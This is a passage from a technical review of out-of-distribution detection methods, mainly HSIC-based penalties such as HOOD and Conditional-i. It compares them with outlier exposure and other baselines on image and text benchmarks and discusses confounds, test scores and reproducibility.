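RecOE performs far better on ImageNet-1K, including on near outliers, where its FPR95 is 41.18%, compared with 63.25% for VPC. On far outliers, its FPR95 is 31.46%, slightly worse than the 27.93% for Mahalanobis++, which needs no training outliers.

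Much of RecOE's 26-point lead over outlier exposure doesn't require better features. On ImageNet-1K, freezing the network and learning only the two matrices gave an FPR95 of 46.78%. This accounts for 15 of the 26 points, all from a new way of scoring an ordinary classifier's features. As with HOOD, comparing training methods while also changing the score overstates the effect of the training.

The outlier subspace also adds little. A version trained and tested with only the inlier subspace reached 38.18%, within one standard deviation (2.04 points) of the full method. This is useful if new outliers vary in directions that the training outliers did not, because a detector can then rely on how poorly the new outliers fit the inliers.

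### Independence from the background

The pairing problem does not arise when the two variables come from the same input. A photograph of a duck on a lake already pairs the bird with the water, so shuffling the backgrounds among photographs would destroy a real relationship.

Zhang and Ranganath penalise this kind of dependence in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They call the background a nuisance, which varies between inputs but has no bearing on the class. They focus on outliers that share a nuisance with the inliers. For example, a classifier that distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds might be given an image of a boat on water. If the classifier has learned to recognise water, it will confidently call the boat a waterbird.

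The simplest remedy would be to make the features independent of the background. But if nearly all the waterbirds in the training set are on water, removing information about the background also removes most of the information about the bird. Zhang and Ranganath therefore first reweight the training examples so that label $y$ and nuisance $n$ become independent. Each example gets the weight

$$\frac{p(y)}{p(y \mid n)}$$

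Suppose both labels are equally common and 90% of the birds are on the matching background. A waterbird on water gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a waterbird on land gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. After weighting, all four combinations of bird and background count equally.

The full loss is the weighted cross-entropy plus $\lambda\, I(n; z, y)$, the mutual information between the nuisance (here, the background) and the feature and label together. The penalty includes the label because a feature can give no information about the background on its own but determine it completely once the label is known. An example is a feature that is 1 for waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, and 0 otherwise. In a training step, a second network, the critic, learns to predict the background from the feature and the label. The better it predicts, the larger the penalty. The classifier then takes a step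 to reduce the weighted loss, and the critic trains again.

Unlike HOOD's penalty, this one lowers the dependence between an inlier's feature and another property of the same inlier, and it needs no outliers. A fixed network can have a nonzero true value of $I(n; z, y)$, so the penalty has a gradient even without estimation error.

Zhang and Ranganath tested the method on images of birds, celebrity faces and coloured digits. Reweighting alone raised the AUROC of the energy score from 82.14% to 86.86% on the bird images when label and background were moderately correlated. Five other training methods designed to handle changing backgrounds scored between 81% and 83%.

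The independence penalty is used with the Mahalanobis score, which is computed directly from the features. Combining the penalty with reweighting generally improved detection of outliers with familiar backgrounds, but not on the digits. Results on faces varied widely when the correlation was strong. At $\lambda = 1$, the features still carried some information about the nuisance.

The method requires knowing the nuisance in advance, though a rough substitute can be enough. On the bird images, using the outer border of each picture instead of a background label gave similar results.

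### Information about the in-or-out label

Detection depends on another pair of variables, an input's feature and the label $Y$ that marks the input as an inlier or an outlier. These two have a real joint distribution, and dependence between them is desirable because no detector can work from a feature that has no information about $Y$. In the earlier four-point example, adding 10 to every outlier feature raises the feature's information about $Y$ from 0 to 1 bit but doesn't change HSIC.

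Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, build a loss around this quantity. They leave the trained network alone and look for a random transformation of its feature $z$ into a new feature $\tilde z$ that minimises

$$-D(\tilde z) + \alpha\big[I(z; \tilde z) - \beta\, I(\tilde z; Y)\big]$$

$D$ is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the inlier and outlier distributions of $\tilde z$. Maximizing $D$ separates the two distributions, but maximizing it alone has no solution because features can be arbitrarily far apart. The bracketed expression limits this separation by favouring a compressed feature that keeps its information about $Y$.

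Mondal and colleagues make the problem tractable by treating each component of the feature separately and assuming a distribution for the outliers. Different assumptions lead to different transformations, some of which resemble existing tricks such as clipping large activations. A piecewise linear transformation based on their theory ranked among the top three of 21 detectors on every dataset and network they tested.

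### Comparisons with HOOD

None of these papers reports a direct comparison with HOOD or Conditional-i. Lin and colleagues' comparison with an MMD baseline is still the only test of HSIC against another penalty on the distance or direction between inlier and outlier features.

The separation loss can be compared indirectly with HOOD, because Wu and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both used outlier exposure as a baseline on CIFAR-100, with the same type of network and training outliers from the same collection. They treated different groups as positive when computing FPR95, but that choice doesn't affect AUROC. Over outlier exposure, HOOD raised AUROC from 86.82% to 87.93%, or to 88.37% with strongly distorted outliers. The separation and clustering losses raised it from 92.21% to 94.00%.

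The improvements are similar in size, but the experiments differ too much to rank the methods. Lin and colleagues trained from scratch and included CIFAR-10 among their test outliers, while Wu and colleagues fine-tuned and tested only on far outliers in that experiment. HOOD also replaces outlier exposure, whereas the separation loss is used alongside it.

The two penalties could complement each other, since HSIC draws the outliers together and the separation loss determines the region where they lie. Comparing models trained with each penalty alone and with both, using the same test score, would show whether drawing the outliers together still helps once they are in the spare dimensions.

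## Results on images

Nearly all the evidence on how well HSIC penalties work on images comes from the two papers that introduced them. Both report that the penalties outperform outlier exposure and the energy loss when all the methods train on the same real outliers. The size of the advantage varies widely between test sets, and HOOD's lead on CIFAR-100 is much smaller in the second paper.

### HOOD's main comparison

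Lin and colleagues trained every network from scratch for 100 epochs, with two outliers for each inlier. They used WideResNet-40-2, a fairly small image network, for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and ResNet18 for Places365. The training outliers for CIFAR-100 came from 80 Million Tiny Images, minus its overlap with CIFAR. The outliers for the other two datasets came from ImageNet-21K, which has about 22,000 categories, minus the 1,000 categories of ImageNet-1K. They trained each method five times and tested each trained network ten times. The baselines are reimplementations based on their authors' code.

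The table gives averages over four or five sets of test outliers, with standard deviations. Outliers are the positive class, so FPR95 is the share of inliers wrongly flagged, and random guessing would give an AUPR of about 17%.

| Inliers | Training | FPR95 | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 47.61 ± 1.30% | 86.82 ± 0.43% | 58.48 ± 0.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy loss | 43.53 ± 2.34% | 86.02 ± 1.05% | 56.94 ± 2.27% |
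| CIFAR-100 | HOOD | 43.81 ± 0.95% | 87.93 ± 0.27% | 59.90 ± 0.71% |
| Places365 | Outlier exposure | 78.91 ± 1.60% | 73.09 ± 0.38% | 38.46 ± 0.61% |
| Places365 | Energy loss | 58.27 ± 1.19% | 80.29 ± 0.36% | 51.29 ± 1.56% |
| Places365 | HOOD | 53.85 ± 2.26% | 81.15 ± 0.96% | 48.57 ± 2.17% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Outlier exposure | 7.77 ± 2.20% | 98.54 ± 0.49% | 96.62 ± 1.28% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Energy loss | 0.00 ± 0.00% | 99.94 ± 0.01% | 99.89 ± 0.01% |
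| Tiny-ImageNet | HOOD | 0.01 ± 0.01% | 99.98 ± 0.01% | 99.77 ± 0.22% |

On CIFAR-100, HOOD and the energy loss are tied on FPR95. HOOD's 3.8-point lead over outlier exposure is about five times the expected standard error for five runs of each, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Much of the lead may still come from HOOD's test score, since outlier exposure reaches 40.72% when it uses that score.

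On Places365, HOOD is 25 points better than outlier exposure on FPR95. It is 4.4 points better than the energy loss on FPR95 but 2.7 points worse on AUPR. Lin and colleagues' claim that HOOD always performs best is true only of a version that also distorts the training outliers.

Tiny-ImageNet is too easy a benchmark to rank HOOD against the energy loss. One set of test outliers consists of photographs from the 800 ImageNet categories that Tiny-ImageNet leaves out. Although these are near outliers, all the methods that trained on real outliers, including outlier exposure, have an FPR95 of 0.00% on them. Oddly, outlier exposure has a higher FPR95, 27.29%, on house numbers, which look nothing like the inliers.

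The networks may have learned to detect how the images were prepared. Tiny-ImageNet's pictures come at 64 × 64 pixels, but Lin and colleagues had to shrink and crop the other ImageNet photographs, which could leave a trace. The house-number images are smaller and need enlarging, which would leave a different trace. Passing the inliers through the same resizing steps as the outliers would test this.

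### Distorting the real outliers

Lin and colleagues get their best results by applying RandAugment to the real training outliers but not to the inliers. They use four operations at strength 10, which is milder than the setting that turns inliers into fabricated outliers. The augmentation lowers HOOD's FPR95 from 43.81% to 34.44% on CIFAR-100 and from 53.85% to 48.29% on Places365, and raises AUPR by eight to ten points on both.

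Outlier exposure doesn't benefit in the same way. On CIFAR-100, distortion raises its FPR95 from 47.61% to 58.24% and lowers its AUROC from 86.82% to 81.29%. On Places365, FPR95 and AUPR improve slightly but AUROC falls.

In experiments on CIFAR-100, Lin and colleagues varied the number of distortion operations while keeping the strength at 10. HOOD's performance improved with up to four operations and declined with more. Outlier exposure did worse with distortion than without it at every setting, and got worse as operations were added. Lin and colleagues conclude that HOOD is better than outlier exposure at learning from varied outliers, and that very heavy distortion obscures the image's content with noise.

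The contraction account suggests another reason for the difference. Distorted outliers probably have more varied features, and HOOD's average penalty grows with that variation, so distortion would make the penalty pull the outliers together more strongly. Outlier exposure gives every outlier the same target however varied the batch is. The two methods also use different test scores here, so some of the difference may not come from training.

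On CIFAR-100, FPR95 improves by more than nine points, but AUROC rises by less than half a point, from 87.93% to 88.37%. The results for individual test sets account for this difference.

### What the averages hide

The next table gives the AUROC of the CIFAR-100 networks on each set of test outliers.

| Test outliers | Outlier exposure | Energy loss | HOOD | HOOD, distorted outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
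| Textures | 88.05% | 86.92% | 88.56% | 94.64% |
| House numbers | 90.09% | 90.24% | 94.06% | 98.36% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 88.70% | 90.23% | 91.06% | 94.40% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 87.19% | 91.44% | 90.34% | 91.91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.06% | 71.29% | 75.63% | 62.53% |

HOOD beats outlier exposure on all four far sets, by an average of 2.5 points without distortion and 6.3 points with it. On CIFAR-10, the only near set, HOOD is 4.4 points behind, and distortion increases the deficit to 17.5 points. The standard deviations on CIFAR-10 are between 0.3 and 1.1 points, so noise does not explain these differences.

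HOOD's 75.63% on CIFAR-10 is close to the 75.4% that Hendrycks and colleagues measured for an ordinary classifier with the same type of network and no training outliers. With distorted outliers, HOOD does much worse. Its AUPR is 20.83%, barely above guessing, and it flags 78.73% of inliers to catch 95% of the CIFAR-10 images. The same network flags only 7.02% of inliers to catch the same share of house numbers. The headline FPR95 of 34.44% is an average over cases this different, so it is not useful to a user who expects near outliers.

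The test score may cause part of the weakness. A CIFAR-10 truck probably activates the network much as a CIFAR-100 pickup truck does, which would give it a large inner product with the pickup truck class mean. The energy score also depends on how strongly the network responds, and it does even worse on CIFAR-10 than HOOD's score. The softmax score can still reflect the network's uncertainty between "pickup truck" and "bus". Results for the same HOOD network with the softmax score, listed by test set, would show whether the weakness comes from the features or the score.

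Distorting the training outliers probably makes matters worse because it makes them look unnatural. If the network learns to identify outliers by strange colours and skewed shapes, it will do well on textures and house numbers, but training will push it less to use the subject of an ordinary photograph. Lin and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that HOOD sometimes does worse than other methods when outliers resemble the inliers, and they leave the problem to future work.

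The Places365 networks show a similar split. One of their test sets contains scenes from 69 categories missing from the training classes. No method detects these scenes well. AUROC is 62.30% for outlier exposure, 63.56% for the energy loss, 64.35% for HOOD and 58.80% for HOOD with distorted outliers.

HOOD outperforms both competing methods most clearly when the test outliers are ImageNet-1K photographs and the inliers are again from Places365. Its AUROC is 80.01%, compared with 72.74% for the energy loss and 70.11% for outlier exposure, and distortion raises it to 83.80%. But the training outliers in this experiment also came from ImageNet, though from other categories, so the network may partly be recognising the source they share with the test outliers.

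Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how misleading it can be to draw example outliers and test outliers from the same dataset. They fitted simple detectors to the features of trained classifiers, using example outliers either from the same dataset as the test outliers or only from different datasets. For a linear detector on CIFAR-100 networks, average AUROC was 94.5% with examples from the same dataset and 74.7% with examples from different datasets. A score that used no outliers reached 80.8%.

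Lee and Kang left the networks unchanged, so their figures don't transfer directly to HOOD. The figures are still a reason to trust HOOD's results on textures and house numbers more than its result on ImageNet-1K. Outlier exposure and the energy loss used the same ImageNet pictures in training but brought smaller gains, so HOOD did get something extra from them. It is unclear whether HOOD would help with photographs from an unrelated source.

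### Conditional-i and the effect of shuffling

Wang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100 comparison, but shuffled the whole outlier collection, which had been read in consecutive blocks in the earlier experiments, before drawing batches. They also used a much wider network, WideResNet-28-10, and doubled the inlier batch to 256. For ImageNet-1K, they trained a ResNet18 with outliers from ImageNet-21K. Outliers are again the positive class.

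| Inliers | Training | FPR95 | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 33.41 ± 1.0% | 89.75 ± 0.4% | 57.74 ± 1.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy loss | 33.07 ± 0.2% | 89.57 ± 0.1% | 56.92 ± 0.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | HOOD | 33.20 ± 0.6% | 89.81 ± 0.2% | 59.18 ± 1.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Conditional-i | 32.66 ± 0.2% | 90.03 ± 0.1% | 61.48 ± 0.5% |
| ImageNet-1K | Outlier exposure | 57.32 ± 1.6% | 81.47 ± 0.6% | 45.37 ± 0.8% |
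| ImageNet-1K | Energy loss | 48.90 ± 0.5% | 84.56 ± 0.3% | 46.66 ± 1.0% |
| ImageNet-1K | HOOD | 46.30 ± 0.7% | 84.28 ± 0.2% | 50.50 ± 1.2% |
| ImageNet-1K | Conditional-i | 42.84 ± 0.9% | 86.79 ± 0.2% | 55.00 ± 0.6% |

Every method has a much lower FPR95 on CIFAR-100 than in the earlier paper. Outlier exposure improved by 14.2 points, HOOD by 10.6 and the energy loss by 10.5. HOOD's lead over outlier exposure shrank from 3.8 points to 0.2, and its lead in AUROC from 1.1 points to less than 0.1.

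Wang and colleagues report that shuffling improved all the baselines, but they don't separate its effect from that of the wider network. Lin and colleagues had compared a fixed selection of outliers with a fresh random one and found almost no difference (34.44% against 34.73% for HOOD). If both methods read the collection in blocks, as Wang and colleagues' description implies, a block could fill a batch with outliers of a few related kinds, and the network would learn about the others only much later. The comparison couldn't have revealed this problem, because it would have affected both methods.

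Whatever the cause, it can't be specific to HSIC, because outlier exposure gained the most. The earlier result may have made HOOD look better than it is by comparing it with an underperforming version of outlier exposure.

AUPR stayed within a point of its earlier value for all three methods despite the large changes in FPR95, and HOOD kept its 1.4-point lead over outlier exposure. The new setup evidently helped detect the hardest outliers, which determine FPR95, but did little for the top of the ranking, which matters most for AUPR.

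Conditional-i's advantage on CIFAR-100 is also mostly in AUPR. On FPR95, all four methods are within 0.75 points of each other, which is less than the 1.0-point variation reported for outlier exposure. On AUPR, Conditional-i leads HOOD by 2.3 points, outlier exposure by 3.7 and the energy loss by 4.6, all well beyond the reported variation. Conditional-i would therefore help someone who reviews only the most suspicious inputs, since fewer of them would be false alarms, but would make little difference to someone who has to catch 95% of outliers.

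The gaps on ImageNet-1K are much larger. Conditional-i's FPR95 is 6.1 points lower than the energy loss's and 14.5 points lower than outlier exposure's, and its AUPR is more than eight points higher than both. HOOD does better than the energy loss on FPR95 and AUPR but slightly worse on AUROC. These are the strongest results for HSIC penalties on images, although Conditional-i only matches outlier exposure when both use softmax as the test score.

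The ImageNet-1K experiment has no near outliers. Its four test sets are textures, house numbers and two sets of scenes, the kinds of images on which HOOD already did well. Lin and colleagues removed the ImageNet-1K categories from ImageNet-21K, but the main text doesn't mention this step. If those categories stayed in, every method trained on some inliers as if they were outliers.

Wang and colleagues write that Conditional-i is especially good at distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. That would be a striking reversal of HOOD's weakness and deserves more prominence, but the main text reports only averages and leaves the individual test sets to a supplement. Detection of CIFAR-10 could be good or mediocre given an average AUROC of 90.03% over five sets.

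### Reproducibility

The CIFAR-100 experiments are hard to repeat exactly because 80 Million Tiny Images has been withdrawn. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote and promise to repeat their experiment with other outliers, including 300K Random Images, a cleaned subset of the withdrawn dataset. On the project's code page, they write only that these results will come soon. The repository has two commits, and its only demo is for ImageNet-1K.

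The smaller subset should be large enough, since HOOD worked nearly as well with only 10,000 outliers. A CIFAR-100 comparison using that subset is probably the easiest useful experiment that nobody has published.

Five of each paper's seven authors also worked on the other, so the second paper isn't an independent check on the first. No other group seems to have published a reproduction. The second paper may have reused more than the softmax classifier's numbers, because the three CIFAR-100 figures for ReAct, a detector that clips unusually large activations, are also the same in both papers.

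The choice of settings is another small concern. Wang and colleagues tuned all their methods on a separate set of validation outliers, but Lin and colleagues don't name a validation set. In Lee and Kang's CIFAR-100 experiments, tuning a single constant on the target dataset inflated AUROC by 1.5 points, more than HOOD's 1.1-point lead over outlier exposure in the first paper. Choosing the constant on a designated validation dataset removed the inflation. Any bias in HOOD's results should be smaller, because its settings stayed the same across test sets and the baselines were tuned too.

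### Effects on classification

A detector is of little use if training it makes the classifier much less accurate. Neither HSIC paper reports its networks' accuracy on inliers in its main results, so it is unknown whether HOOD and Conditional-i improve detection but misclassify more inlier images.

Other methods that train on outliers usually lower accuracy only slightly. In tests on OpenOOD v1.5, a standard set of detection benchmarks, *AOE* reports that outlier exposure lowered accuracy from 77.25% to 76.84% on CIFAR-100 and from 86.37% to 85.78% on ImageNet-200, a set of 200 ImageNet classes. DOE, which generates harder outliers during training, lowered accuracy by 6.5 points on ImageNet-200. On apple leaves, Shah measured a balanced accuracy (the average over classes) of 93.4% for the ordinary classifier, 93.6% after outlier exposure and 92.3% after energy fine-tuning.

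Accuracy on ordinary test images may understate the harm from outlier exposure. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, three times each. They then tested them on images of the same classes from other sources (STL-10 and CINIC-10), and on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy on these shifted images by over 10%.

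Their explanation is that the network is trained to be uncertain about a large and varied set of images, and that this uncertainty extends to unusual pictures of familiar things. They also report a significant loss on unshifted inliers. *AOE* found a loss of only 0.4 points on such inliers, using the same type of network and outliers from the same collection, so this loss may depend on details of the training.

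No published experiment has made the same measurement for HSIC penalties. A blurred ship might keep its label more easily under HOOD than under outlier exposure, because HOOD does not train the network to make uncertain predictions. But if the penalty makes the network insensitive to most variation outside its classes, the network could also lose cues that help with unusual inliers.

The version with distorted outliers carries the most obvious risk. As with fabricated outliers, the network may learn to flag inliers that have strange colours or skewed shapes. Testing the trained networks on corrupted CIFAR-100 images would measure both the loss of accuracy and the false alarms.

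### Current benchmarks

Outlier exposure was the main baseline for HOOD in 2022. By 2026 it was a weaker baseline, as the OpenOOD results in *AOE* show. The table gives AUROC, which doesn't depend on the choice of positive class. T2FNorm normalises features during training and uses no outliers. OCL adds one extra class to the classifier and trains it to recognise the outliers. AOE refers to the version that learns its softened targets jointly with the network.

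| Method | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, softmax | 80.27% | 77.76% | 83.34% | 90.13% |
| T2FNorm | 79.84% | 82.73% | 82.72% | 93.38% |
| Outlier exposure | 88.30% | 81.41% | 84.51% | 88.21% |
| OCL | 88.91% | 83.67% | 84.21% | 89.78% |
| AOE | 88.32% | 86.04% | 85.57% | 89.24% |

On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure is worse at detecting far outliers than the ordinary classifier it starts from. T2FNorm, which trains without outliers, is more than five points better. Lee and Kang cite other work in which the advantage of outlier exposure shrinks as the benchmark gets larger. Beating outlier exposure is therefore not enough to make a 2026 method competitive. HOOD and Conditional-i have no results on ImageNet-200.

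On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure helps more with near outliers than with far ones, the opposite of what Hendrycks and colleagues found. This may again be because the training outliers and one of the two near test sets both come from Tiny ImageNet, though from different categories. The shared source also makes the near score hard to compare with HOOD's 75.63% on CIFAR-10, where the training outliers came from a different kind of collection.

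Adding a class for outliers is perhaps the simplest way to use them, but neither HSIC paper includes it as a baseline. In Shah's experiments it was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 99.9% on flowers and a slightly higher balanced accuracy than the ordinary classifier (94.4%). All the inliers in those experiments are apple leaves, so nearly any difference in appearance is enough to identify an outlier.

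Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as an extra class for outliers. It detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Networks trained with HSIC penalties could have the same problem, because they too learn about outliers only from the examples they are given.

Large pretrained image encoders can reduce the need for training outliers. *Category-Extensible Out-of-Distribution Detection via Hierarchical Context Descriptions* (2024) builds a detector called CATEX on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions. On a version of the CIFAR-100 benchmark called SCOOD, CATEX reaches an AUROC of 84.04% without training outliers, compared with 78.46% for outlier exposure with 80 Million Tiny Images. Its accuracy on inliers is also slightly higher (81.99% against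 81.31%). Pretraining on captions gives the network some knowledge of many things outside its classes, which is part of what training outliers are supposed to supply.

Near outliers remain hard to detect even with pretrained features. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) used features from DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels, to detect outliers among inputs to narrow tasks such as reading medical scans. Scoring each input by its distance to the nearest training features gave an FPR95 of 0.9% for outliers from another domain and 79.7% for unfamiliar classes from the same domain. The gap is too wide to depend on which group counts as positive.

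Fine-tuning a network on the narrow task reversed part of this pattern. After fine-tuning, a pretrained ResNet50 had an FPR95 of 61.8% on outliers from the same domain and 38.9% on outliers from other domains. Yang and colleagues argue that nothing in single-domain training makes a classifier keep information about the domain, since every training image shares it. They use a copy of the encoder that has not been fine-tuned to reject inputs from other domains, and the fine-tuned network to handle the rest.

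Training with outliers from other domains could help the network keep that information. An HSIC penalty might work well here, since its best results are on far outliers, but there are no published tests of HSIC penalties on pretrained encoders. The penalty would have to beat the untouched copy, which needs no outliers and already makes very few errors on inputs from other domains.

Detection of near outliers improves only slowly as encoders get larger. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on the features of both ImageNet inliers and a set of difficult ImageNet outliers, to estimate the best any feature-based detector could do. Even with the largest DINOv2 encoder, its AUROC was more than five points short of perfect. Some other encoders did much better than their accuracy would predict, but their pretraining data included ImageNet-21K, the source of the test outliers.

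## Results on text

The evidence for HSIC penalties on text comes from one experiment. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on 20 Newsgroups, a set of about 20,000 posts, to identify which of 20 internet discussion groups each post came from. They took the training outliers from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Hendrycks and colleagues first used this pairing, treating each sentence in the articles as one outlier.

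The six sets of test outliers are SNLI (short sentences from a test of logical inference), IMDB (film reviews), Multi30K (image captions), WMT16 (the English half of a translation test), Yelp (restaurant reviews) and the English Web Treebank, or EWT (web answers, emails, newsgroup posts, product reviews and blogs).

### How a document becomes a feature

The classifier is a two-layer gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that processes text one word at a time and keeps a running summary called the hidden state. Each word updates the first layer's state, which then updates the second layer's. The second layer's state after the last word is the document's feature, and a final linear layer turns it into 20 logits. In pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.model.gru*, which reimplements the network of Hendrycks and colleagues, each word is represented by 50 numbers and the document's feature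 by 128. Wang and colleagues' main text doesn't give the size of their feature.

The components of a GRU's hidden state range from −1 to 1, whereas the image networks' features cannot be negative. HOOD's score takes the absolute value of an inner product, which probably made no difference for images. It could matter for text, because a document whose feature points directly away from a class mean would count as a strong match.

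The standard split leaves about 12,000 posts for training, so five epochs with batches of 64 take roughly 940 steps, compared with about 19,500 for Conditional-i on CIFAR-100.

### Real outliers

Outliers are the positive class, so FPR95 is the share of newsgroup posts wrongly flagged as outliers. HOOD-bank is the control that uses Conditional-i's memory banks without sorting them by class.

| Training | FPR95 | AUROC | AUPR |
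|---|---|---|---|
| Energy loss | 2.79 ± 0.8% | 99.25 ± 0.2% | 93.67 ± 2.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 2.99 ± 0.8% | 99.16 ± 0.1% | 94.74 ± 0.3% |
| HOOD | 2.03 ± 0.4% | 99.45 ± 0.1% | 95.63 ± 1.0% |
| HOOD-bank | 1.83 ± 0.3% | 99.44 ± 0.1% | 95.87 ± 1.2% |
| Conditional-i | 1.52 ± 0.3% | 99.56 ± 0.1% | 96.45 ± 1.6% |

With about 8,000 test posts, outlier exposure would raise about 240 false alarms and Conditional-i about 120. Halving the false alarms would be useful, but the scores are so close to perfect that the difference is only 1.5 points, less than twice the two methods' combined variation between runs. HOOD and Conditional-i differ by 0.5 points, about equal to their combined variation, and sorting the banks by class accounts for only 0.3 of those points.

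Wang and colleagues consider the advantage clearest on AUPR, where they report that Conditional-i beats HOOD by more than 1%. But the gap in their table is 0.8 points, which is half of Conditional-i's variation.

The training setup seems to matter more than the choice of penalty. In Hendrycks and colleagues' original experiments, outlier exposure flagged 7.0% of posts on average over these six sets (counting the five parts of EWT as one), even at an easier threshold that caught only 90% of outliers. Wang and colleagues' version of the same method is at least four points better, and that improvement is bigger than Conditional-i's lead over their version. This may be because Hendrycks and colleagues only fine-tuned a finished classifier on outliers for two epochs. They note that including the outliers from the start usually works better.

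A much simpler method does about as well as Conditional-i. Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021), in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, trained a two-layer GRU on the same inliers and training outliers, but labelled the outliers as a 21st class. FPR95 ranged from 0.76% on Yelp to 3.9% on SNLI, with an average of 1.7% over the five sets other than EWT. The method adds no penalty and no settings to tune. (The outlier exposure figures printed beside these results are the ones measured at the 90% threshold, although the column is labelled FPR95.)

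### Outliers made by editing posts

To train without real outliers, Wang and colleagues edited the newsgroup posts themselves. They used EDA, or easy data augmentation, a set of four random edits that Wei and Zou (2019), in *EDA*, designed to give text classifiers more varied training data. The sentence "A sad, superior human comedy played out on the back roads of life" shows how they work:

- Synonym replacement exchanges some words for synonyms, so "sad" becomes "lamentable".
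- Random insertion adds a synonym of one of the words at a random position, such as "funniness" after "played out on".
- Random swap makes two words trade places, here "the" and "roads".
- Random deletion drops each word with a fixed probability, which here removes "comedy", "played" and "back".

Like the image distortions, EDA's edits leave the class unchanged, so an edited post is still an inlier by the class-based definition. Wei and Zou checked this by running original and edited texts through a trained classifier, and the features of the edited texts closely surrounded those of the originals. Heavier editing might not preserve the class, since Wei and Zou suspect that a sentence missing half its words is unintelligible. Wang and colleagues don't report in their main text how heavily they edited the posts.

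The gaps between methods are much wider with these outliers. The first four rows are for an ordinary classifier trained without any.

| Method | FPR95 | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 52.84 ± 3.1% | 84.27 ± 1.7% | 41.41 ± 6.2% |
| Energy | 41.00 ± 4.1% | 89.95 ± 1.6% | 54.64 ± 7.4% |
| ReAct with energy | 40.24 ± 4.3% | 90.21 ± 1.6% | 55.28 ± 7.8% |
| GradNorm | 39.26 ± 1.4% | 85.36 ± 0.2% | 79.02 ± 0.6% |
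| Outlier exposure, edited posts | 49.89 ± 1.1% | 86.20 ± 0.7% | 61.95 ± 1.4% |
| HOOD, edited posts | 37.92 ± 1.4% | 92.51 ± 0.4% | 78.66 ± 1.2% |
| Conditional-i, edited posts | 33.17 ± 1.1% | 93.12 ± 0.6% | 78.94 ± 1.0% |

Conditional-i's FPR95 is 16.7 points lower than outlier exposure's and 6.1 points lower than that of GradNorm, the best method that doesn't use outliers. Both gaps are far larger than the variation between runs. HOOD beats GradNorm by only 1.3 points on FPR95 but by 7 points on AUROC.

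Outlier exposure probably does badly because its two goals conflict. It trains the classifier to classify a post confidently but to spread its probability evenly over the classes for a nearly identical edited post. HOOD and Conditional-i don't specify an output for the edited posts, and where their small penalty conflicts with the classification loss, the classification loss can outweigh it. The penalty would then do little harm, but it might not help much.

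The AUPR results give some reason to suspect that the test score accounts for part of the gain. GradNorm uses no outliers in training, yet it matches both HSIC methods at about 79%, while energy reaches only 55%. GradNorm's score is the length of the feature vector multiplied by a measure of how uneven the class probabilities are, and the scores of HOOD and Conditional-i also grow with feature length. Applying Conditional-i's score to the ordinary text classifier would show how much of the gain depends on the penalty, but Wang and colleagues report that test only for ImageNet-1K.

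The source of the outliers matters more than the method. Using Wikipedia sentences instead of edited posts as outliers lowers FPR95 by 32 points for Conditional-i, 36 for HOOD and 47 for outlier exposure.

The outlier-free rows agree only partly with an independent benchmark, pytorch-ood's *Newsgroups 20*, which uses the same type of GRU and three sets of test outliers. The benchmark gives an AUROC of 88.4% for energy and 80.5% for softmax, close to the figures above, but it gives 83.5% for the Mahalanobis score, compared with 65.4% in Wang and colleagues' experiment. According to the benchmark's documentation, nobody can reproduce the original results exactly because the dictionaries that turned words into numbers are no longer available.

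### What the test sets measure

Newsgroup posts differ from image captions in much more than topic. They are usually longer, address other readers, and may quote earlier messages. A detector could use any of these differences to tell the two apart without learning which topics the 20 groups cover.

Length is an especially easy cue because the training outliers are single sentences and most posts are not. Three of the six test sets (SNLI, Multi30K and WMT16) also consist of single sentences. Thulasidasan and colleagues' results on two other sets of inliers, SST and TREC, suggest that length can matter a great deal. SST contains single sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and TREC contains single questions. The table gives FPR95 for the classifier with an extra class.

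| Test outliers | Usual length | SST as inliers | TREC as inliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Paragraphs | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Yelp | Paragraphs | 0.06% | 0.0% |
| SNLI | One sentence | 20.9% | 12.0% |
| WMT16 | One sentence | 31.6% | 4.7% |
| Multi30K | One sentence | 70.9% | 8.3% |

The detector identifies long texts as outliers almost perfectly but has more trouble with short ones, whatever their topic. With SST film reviews as inliers, it detects IMDB film reviews but fails on image captions. IMDB reviews are also positive or negative, so they aren't outliers under the class-based definition.

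On 20 Newsgroups, the same method also detects the long IMDB and Yelp reviews, so length can't be the only cue. Genre isn't enough to explain the results either. One part of EWT consists of newsgroup posts, which should be the hardest outliers to detect, but in the experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues, outlier exposure had an AUROC of 98.7% on them and 93.5% on IMDB.

Differences in how the text was prepared may have made the posts easy to distinguish from the outliers. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.txt.newsgroups* describes the benchmark's version of 20 Newsgroups as stemmed, meaning that word endings are removed ("running" becomes "run"). If the outliers kept their endings, a few words would be enough to identify most of them. Hendrycks and colleagues processed the training outliers to resemble the inliers more closely, but Wang and colleagues' main text doesn't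 describe how they prepared either group.

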